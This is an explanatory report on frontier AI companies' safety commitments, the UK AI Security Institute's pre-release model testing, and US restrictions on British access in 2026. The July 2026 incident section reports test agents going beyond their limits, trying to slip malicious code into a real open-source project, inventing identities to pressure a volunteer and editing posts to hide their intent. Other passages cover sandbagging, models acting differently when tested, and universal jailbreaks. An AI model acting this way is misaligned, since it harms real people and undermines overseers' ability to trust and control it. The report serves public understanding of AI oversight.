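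The commentator Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Others disputed how binding the old policy had been. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment.

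Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments is a narrower question. In its favour, Anthropic met the condition for changing its approach by publishing the new text and its reasons. It has also shown some restraint since. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, too consequential to release without tight restrictions.

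The signatories allowed for change "given the evolving state of the science", but Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy had little to do with science. The company has never withdrawn from the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, yet Anthropic now says in its own policy that it cannot make a similar promise alone. The case that it broke the commitments seems stronger to the extent that the change rests on competition. Even so, the rewrite is better described as a retreat from the promise than as a proven breach, because nobody has shown that Anthropic went ahead with a model that was too dangerous.

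### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had already made an exception for competition. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025 and still current in June 2026, it commits not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capabilities also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements to account for the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than those of the other companies and show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise.

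Those conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. Its leaders can also overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

The evidence on Google DeepMind is mixed. METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which was current in December 2025. Six months later, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. By then Google DeepMind had strengthened the framework in other ways with version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The new version added an early tier of thresholds for significant but not yet severe harm, and extended coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment. If a model reaches one of the higher thresholds, the company must review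 a written case that it is safe before deploying it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

Meta's earlier framework made one of the plainest promises, saying "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta published a longer framework that added loss of control to the risks it covers, but a reviewer judged that Meta, too, had backed away from its pause commitments.

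The panel saw a common pattern in which companies no longer had to apply their rules strictly if competitors did not apply similar ones. Each exception may look reasonable on its own, but together they could leave every company waiting for another to apply strict rules first. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time.

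The grades did not follow these changes closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic's framework a C+. The grade rose to a B- in July 2026, after the company had dropped its pause promise, because reviewers found the new documents the most detailed in the industry. A higher grade therefore does not necessarily mean that a company is keeping its word.

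### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a breach concerns transparency. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, without publishing any results of safety tests. Google called the release "experimental" but opened the model to all its free users within days. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who ran the product, said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card, its usual report on such tests, when the experimental period ended.

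Journalists then asked whether any government had tested the model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered questions about AISI or its American counterpart, although Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models. Google published an eight-page model card with a brief section on safety on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April, Google published a fuller version, which described specific tests and reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

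Four months later, a cross-party group of politicians accused the company of breaking its word. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August and addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, has 63 signatories, though TIME reported 60. The signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, as well as MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK, which organised the letter, is part of a movement that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

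The signatories said that Google had released the model without being as open as commitment VIII requires about how outsiders, such as governments, help to assess its models. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and other outsiders tested each model and when.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that testers including AISI had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

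### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

In a detailed background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argued that Google broke the spirit of commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly broke commitment VIII.

The first charge is weak. Google said it had tested the model before release, and nobody produced evidence that it had not. Google could largely decide for itself whether to use outside evaluations. The most troubling fact in the dispute for British oversight is that AISI received the model after the public did, but Google had not promised in Seoul to give any government early access.

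It is less clear whether the delay in publishing the model card broke the commitments. Commitment VII calls for public transparency, and the signatories also affirmed the practice of publicly reporting what their models can do. Google can point out that neither passage sets a deadline and that it did publish the card. Its critics can answer that a safety report is most useful when people start using a model, and that a free product open to anyone is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word. The critics are right that the model was deployed despite the label "experimental", which the Seoul signatories never mentioned. But their case still depends on reading a deadline into the text, and one of their own demands was that Google set one.

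The critics have the better case on commitment VIII. Google's best defence is that the text sets no date and requires a general explanation of how outsiders are involved in assessing its models, not a list of testers for each one. On that reading, the mention of external testers on 28 April gave little detail but was sufficient, and the statements in August removed any doubt that Google had complied.

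Commitment VIII specifically calls for an explanation of how governments are involved. Google's April document did not show whether any government had taken part, and Google had not answered a direct question about this. It could not easily claim commercial secrecy, because the exception for sensitive information in commitment VII covers only the first six commitments, and AGORA's copy of the text has no such exception for commitment VIII. The more natural reading is that Google failed to give the required explanation for about five months, then gave it to journalists after politicians had complained.

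Other companies also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to issue a safety report for its Deep Research tool in February 2025, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that the campaign had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London.

TIME's account of the dispute includes no response from the British government. Peter Kyle, who was Technology Secretary at the time, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but he still had no power to do so when the letter appeared.

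## How the AI Security Institute tests models before release

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that three of the four leading AI developers had not let AISI test their new models before release. Sunak had announced at the summit that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In its summary of the report, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the three and Google DeepMind as the exception. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public.

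Meta's Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This was awkward for British ministers because their own summit statement had tied outside testing to each developer's home government.

Access improved within months. In June 2024, Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that AISI had tested 16 models by that November. Officials told Hersey that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", and that the promised legislation would make it easier to recruit more companies. The total had passed 30 by December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's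 *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also tests models after release, so these totals do not show how many it tested beforehand.

### What the companies have promised

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three deal mostly with matters such as public services, scientific research and data centres, and none mentions testing before release.

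In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, the two sides agreed only to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI. OpenAI promised even less that July in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), under which cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

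Google DeepMind went furthest, agreeing in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information about what those models can do. The memorandum lasts 36 months. It does not specify over whom AISI has priority or whether access starts before a model's public release. Isaac and Larter (2025) explained in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that a second memorandum, between the company and AISI itself, concerns "foundational security and safety research".

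A company can therefore keep a model from AISI without breaking its memorandum. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the reports about Claude 3. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might hold back further models. That dispute was with Washington as much as with the companies, and access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

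### What testers receive

If a company agrees to a test, it usually gives AISI access through an API, a connection that lets AISI's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The model stays on the developer's computers. AISI tests a "checkpoint", a version of the model saved at one point in its development. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI sometimes gets access to the checkpoint before the public release or with different safeguards from the public version.

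The difference in safeguards matters because AISI tests both what a model can do and how well the developer has protected it. Testers need the safeguards switched on to assess that protection, but to measure capabilities they need a model that will attempt dangerous tasks, since a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. A tester with only the public interface can assess the safeguards but will often fail to measure the model's capabilities.

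The depth of access has varied. The paper *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from Anthropic's published material that AISI had received only the shallowest access in June 2024, and noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. By 2025, developers were providing "deep system access" for work on safeguards, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In 2026, AISI was able to get the filters that block hacking requests disabled on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

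AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), although someone who stole the weights could. The memoranda also give AISI no right to a company's internal documents or test results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to share technical information, but they decide what to share.

AISI rarely discloses how long its testers have. In its account of testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, for example, it did not say when access began or how long it lasted. Testing time can change the results considerably. In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the tools and instructions around it, and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model itself did not change, so a team with only a few days might have reported the lower score.

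### What AISI tests

AISI first tests a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for each subject. People with PhDs or equivalent experience score 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Next, AISI asks the model to write step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models grade the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. To check the grades, AISI has tried some of the instructions in a laboratory.

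AISI also runs studies with people, because the tests above don't show whether a model would help a beginner. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of producing a workable version were 4.7 times as high for the group with models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about one in three of the model group would have. Writing instructions is very different from carrying them out, although AISI reports that novices with a model have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

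AISI tests models' hacking ability with short puzzles and longer simulated attacks, both described below. Its autonomy tests check whether a model can complete long software tasks, do simplified AI research and carry out steps towards copying itself, such as buying computing power. AISI also studies how models persuade people and how people become emotionally dependent on them.

To test safeguards, AISI's experts pose as attackers and try to make a model answer requests its developer has forbidden. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many such requests, and record how much effort it takes to find one. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. The stronger systems took far more work, so the time an expert needs is a more useful measure than whether the attack eventually succeeds.

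More capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI found that general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributed the differences mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. Protection within a single model also varied by type of misuse, and was often much stronger for biological weapons than for other kinds.

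### The joint tests with the United States in 2024

The first detailed public results from testing a model before its release came from work with the American government. The two countries had agreed earlier in 2024 to develop tests together, as the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* records. Their institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

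Between them, the US and UK institutes covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, but they ran separate tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests", and noted that the biology results came only from the US institute. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that the US institute had built a language-model grader to judge the answers in its safeguard tests. Using different tests can help the institutes catch each other's mistakes, but it makes their scores harder to combine.

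The US AISI and UK AISI also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, and published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that month. In its own safety report on o1, OpenAI acknowledged that the institutes had tested "a version" of the model but left out their findings.

### The 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it for general release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results of two kinds of test.

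The short puzzles are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts them by the skill a person would need to solve them. No model could solve any expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

A real attack requires many such steps in the right order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's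 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, called Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

AISI judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-protected company. But the model was still making progress when it reached its token limit, so an attacker with more money might have got further.

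*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise on The Last Ones from three successes in April to six could be chance, because three out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss as chance because no model had completed it before. Either way, within a month the developer had improved on the version that AISI tested in April.

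### How quickly scores have risen

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute combined two years of test results for models released between 2022 and October 2025. It normally gave a model ten attempts at each task and averaged the success rates. The table shows some of the largest changes. For the first four measures, it gives the best model's score at each date.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
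|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Biology questions, relative to the experts' score | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Expert effort needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (a system released six months later) |

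AISI also estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, was doubling at least every eight months. The self-replication results warrant more caution, because the tasks were simplified and models did much worse at the later steps, such as keeping a copy running.

The last row compares only two systems, and the improvement was far from general. Simple, widely known methods still broke the safeguards on some other recent systems. Safeguards on open-weight models were even weaker, because users can remove them with little effort.

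Several of these figures became outdated in 2026. The December report described models that struggled beyond the first stage of a simulated attack, but by April Mythos Preview had completed an entire attack. The AI Security Institute has also found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard on a leading closed model therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year before an open-weight model has similar abilities.

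### Who sees the results

AISI shares its findings with the developer, the government's security experts and other governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The public sees much less of them. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

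That reason does not explain all the secrecy. AISI did not name the models or companies in its trends report, which it said was not meant for comparing developers. Readers therefore cannot tell whose safeguards an expert defeated in 10 minutes and whose lasted 7 hours. A hospital or bank choosing between models would want to know. Once the developer had fixed the flaw, the names alone would do little to help an attacker. But a company that expected public embarrassment might not submit its next model for testing.

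According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities "before their AI systems are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a departmental report, write that AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Whittaker adds that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described working with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards.

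Some of these findings probably changed products, since the companies had good reason to fix flaws that AISI had shown them. But the accounts are too general to connect a particular finding with a particular change before a model's release. They also concern safeguards, which a company can often repair without delaying a launch. None describes a developer holding back a model because AISI found it too dangerous.

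The developer makes the final decision on release, even if AISI finds a severe danger. The government's fact sheet says only that AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own tests went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. To see the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them open internet access and had the developers' hacking filters switched off.

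In ten of the runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, though most of the 17 were part of one long effort by one agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In that effort, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press a volunteer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but the institute admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

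The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security team spotted data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI also found that it had set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed without breaking the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because in other runs the agent broke the rules even when it had everything it needed.

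The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, having tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed its tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause, so AISI might not have been able to run all its hacking tests on the model even if the company had submitted it.

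The incident is evidence both for and against AISI's approach. The institute found behaviour it had never seen so clearly outside a laboratory, and it published an unusually frank account of its own mistakes. But testing a dangerous model realistically is also dangerous. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

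### What testing before release can miss

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI has confirmed that some models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, and can do so subtly. To see whether models do this unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning revealed a plan to underperform. In a few cases, however, models noticed the test and acted differently.

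The search offers limited reassurance because the monitor could catch only what was visible in the records. AISI acknowledged that models might have been sandbagging in ways it could not detect, and expected detection to become harder if models wrote down less of their reasoning. In the July incident, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the agent may have acted more recklessly because it thought the situation was fictional. A model that suspects it is being tested could therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

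Most of the other known errors make models look less capable than they are. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model, does not always build the best tools for it, and does not use as much computing power as it could. After release, users have months to find better methods, and the developer may connect the model to new tools or replace it with an improved version. A low score before release is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is good evidence that it has at least the ability measured.

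Testing before public release may also come too late, because the developer may already be using the model internally to build the next one. The three memoranda don't give AISI access at that stage. After the July incident, AISI warned that harm could come from capable agents inside a company as well as from misuse by the public.

On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day and suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies to check how they manage risks (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times,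 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

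## British access to new models and United States policy in 2026

Until 2026, AISI needed only a company's permission to test an unreleased model. That year, the US government began deciding which foreigners could have access to the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has an American parent, so US officials can cut AISI off from most of the models it most wants to test. In September they blocked its access to models from two of the three companies, but they reversed that decision in October.

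### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order calling for a framework in which AI companies would give the US government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, participation would be voluntary, and the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government could immediately impose export controls on a company that did not cooperate.

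The order covered American access and did not restrict AISI's. But the British and American institutes had tested models side by side in 2024, and giving one government formal early access made it more likely that the other would have to wait. If a company finished a model 30 days before launch and the American review took 20 days (both figures are invented), AISI would have ten days left, less than the two weeks its staff once spent improving the tools around a single model.

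On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without any general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that US officials feared the models could help with cyber-attacks and be used by Chinese or Russian intelligence services. The government did not publish the letter, and three days later the law firm Bristows still found the nature of the concern unclear, in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026).

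Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody. According to a University of Surrey press release, British customers lost both models without warning and got them back on 1 July, 19 days later. A company that could separate its users in time would have cut off the British and kept serving the Americans.

The restriction covered foreigners in general, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to show either model to AISI. The Commerce Department first authorised release to specific trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by 25 July, so any interruption to its work on that model lasted at most six weeks.

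Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety. That seems fair from a British point of view. A 19-day ban does limited damage, but a hospital or bank that builds a service on an American model now has to plan for another ban.

### Control by request

The US government next intervened in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed without a letter from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, Gold reported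 for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework in the June order did not yet exist. OpenAI was therefore accepting limits under a process with no written rules, two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's best models. British firms outside the approved group had to wait, with no published criteria to meet and no official to appeal to. AISI, however, was testing a version of GPT-5.6 by late July.

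According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the administration was by then dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. In early August, US officials met technology executives to settle the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it would cover only "closed" models, which stay under their developers' control. AISI therefore does not need American consent to work on open-weight models, but these are months behind the best closed ones.

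### What put AISI's access in doubt

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers. The omission mattered because the model had relaxed safeguards, as IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted, and because AISI could not buy access as it could to a model on general sale.

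In response, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At that stage, the Mythos decision could have been an isolated case.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

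US officials wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes sense because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives whoever has it first a head start in fixing them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so the same reasoning supports giving British testers the model soon.

A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra shows that the policy, if it existed, did not always deny Britain access before release. It may have allowed AISI access once American testers had finished. The date of the request is also unclear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would mean it was made before 1 September. In its launch announcement,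 Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to foreign partners, which fits that account. But Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, so it may have acted on its own.

On 29 September, while the request still stood, the six developers agreed to audits and controls with President Trump in the White House Accord. British users may benefit, because they use many of the same models. The Accord did not settle AISI's access, however. All three companies with British memoranda had made new safety promises to the US government while it was keeping two of them from sharing models with Britain.

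The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal did not require them to do so.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. If the restriction began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

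### The ministerial statement of 12 October

The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked "over the last few weeks" with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

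"Regain" would have been more accurate than "retain", at least for Anthropic, because AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. A British official had also confirmed that the White House wanted other models held back. Narayan did not mention the American request or either company it affected.

The test of Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that the access problem was over, because Gemini is a Google model and Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind was the developer most likely to keep cooperating anyway, since it is based in London and had promised priority access. The restriction may have been wider than Politico reported, because Butcher's summary of the Telegraph lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again. Even then, a test of an Anthropic or OpenAI model would have been better evidence. Narayan may have had such a test in mind when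 he referred to the latest generation, but he named only Google's model.

He also did not tell MPs whether the US government had put anything in writing, how long before release AISI would receive a model, or whether American testers would still go first. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), added only that the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. MPs could conclude that AISI was testing new models again, but not that it would be able to test future ones.

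### AISI and its American counterpart

AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration formed it in 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute, which had run tests with AISI in 2024.

Like AISI, CAISI relies on agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. That gave it agreements with five developers, while Britain has memoranda with three. The two countries differ more in what they can do if a company refuses. Neither AISI nor CAISI can fine a company, but the department that houses CAISI showed in June that it could stop one from serving foreign customers.

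CAISI has more reliable access to new models than AISI, but it may be less capable of testing them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in September that AISI has more overall capacity and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". American evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The American government therefore has practical reasons to want British testers involved, such as getting a second set of results to check against its own.

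Good relations between AISI and CAISI do not protect AISI's access to new models. The September request came from a White House office concerned with cyber security, and CAISI's scientists had no obvious way to overrule it.

### Valued partner or dependent one

Ministers can argue that AISI's expertise makes it too useful to exclude. The White House backed down within weeks, and the companies kept working with the institute. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), its study of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a British test. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside it, which suggests that the company did not want to end its work with AISI. Britain has also done better than the European Union's cyber-security agency, ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

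Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 decision. He called it "just the start of what is to come" and said any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years is "unserious". He argued that US officials increasingly treat their lead in AI as a security asset and so could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The defence think tank RUSI had warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the June controls might be the beginning of such a shift. Unrelated disputes could also affect British access. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might see American software sooner if it regulated online speech less.

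Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, blamed the voluntary system and called for mandatory testing. A British law requiring companies to submit models would remove the company's choice, but it would not lift an American export ban. It would therefore address the Mythos 5.1 decision only if Anthropic made that decision freely.

McBride's side has the better account of September. AISI was just as expert on the day it lost access as on the day it got it back, and it had no means of objecting except through ministers. October is harder to interpret. The White House may have relented because it valued AISI's work, or because Narayan and others lobbied hard and the administration wanted something else from Britain. Both explanations fit the known facts, which for each model are these:

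| Model | Released in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected users | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly no |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly no |

The best evidence would come from restricted models released after October 2026, since AISI can't get those any other way. If Anthropic and OpenAI routinely give them to AISI at the same time as CAISI, the partnership probably has some value to the Americans. If AISI gets them only after a minister has intervened, its access depends on diplomacy. Timing matters as much as access itself. AISI could help settle the question by publishing the date it received access to each model and the model's release date, neither of which would help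 an attacker.

A written agreement between the two governments would be another sign. After the June shutdown, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that countries negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. If the US government agreed to a minimum testing period for AISI, or to give notice before suspending access, it would be accepting a limit on its own freedom to act in order to keep Britain involved. Britain renewed an agreement with Canada on 13 October on sharing information and coordinating evaluations, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but Canada cannot supply the American models.

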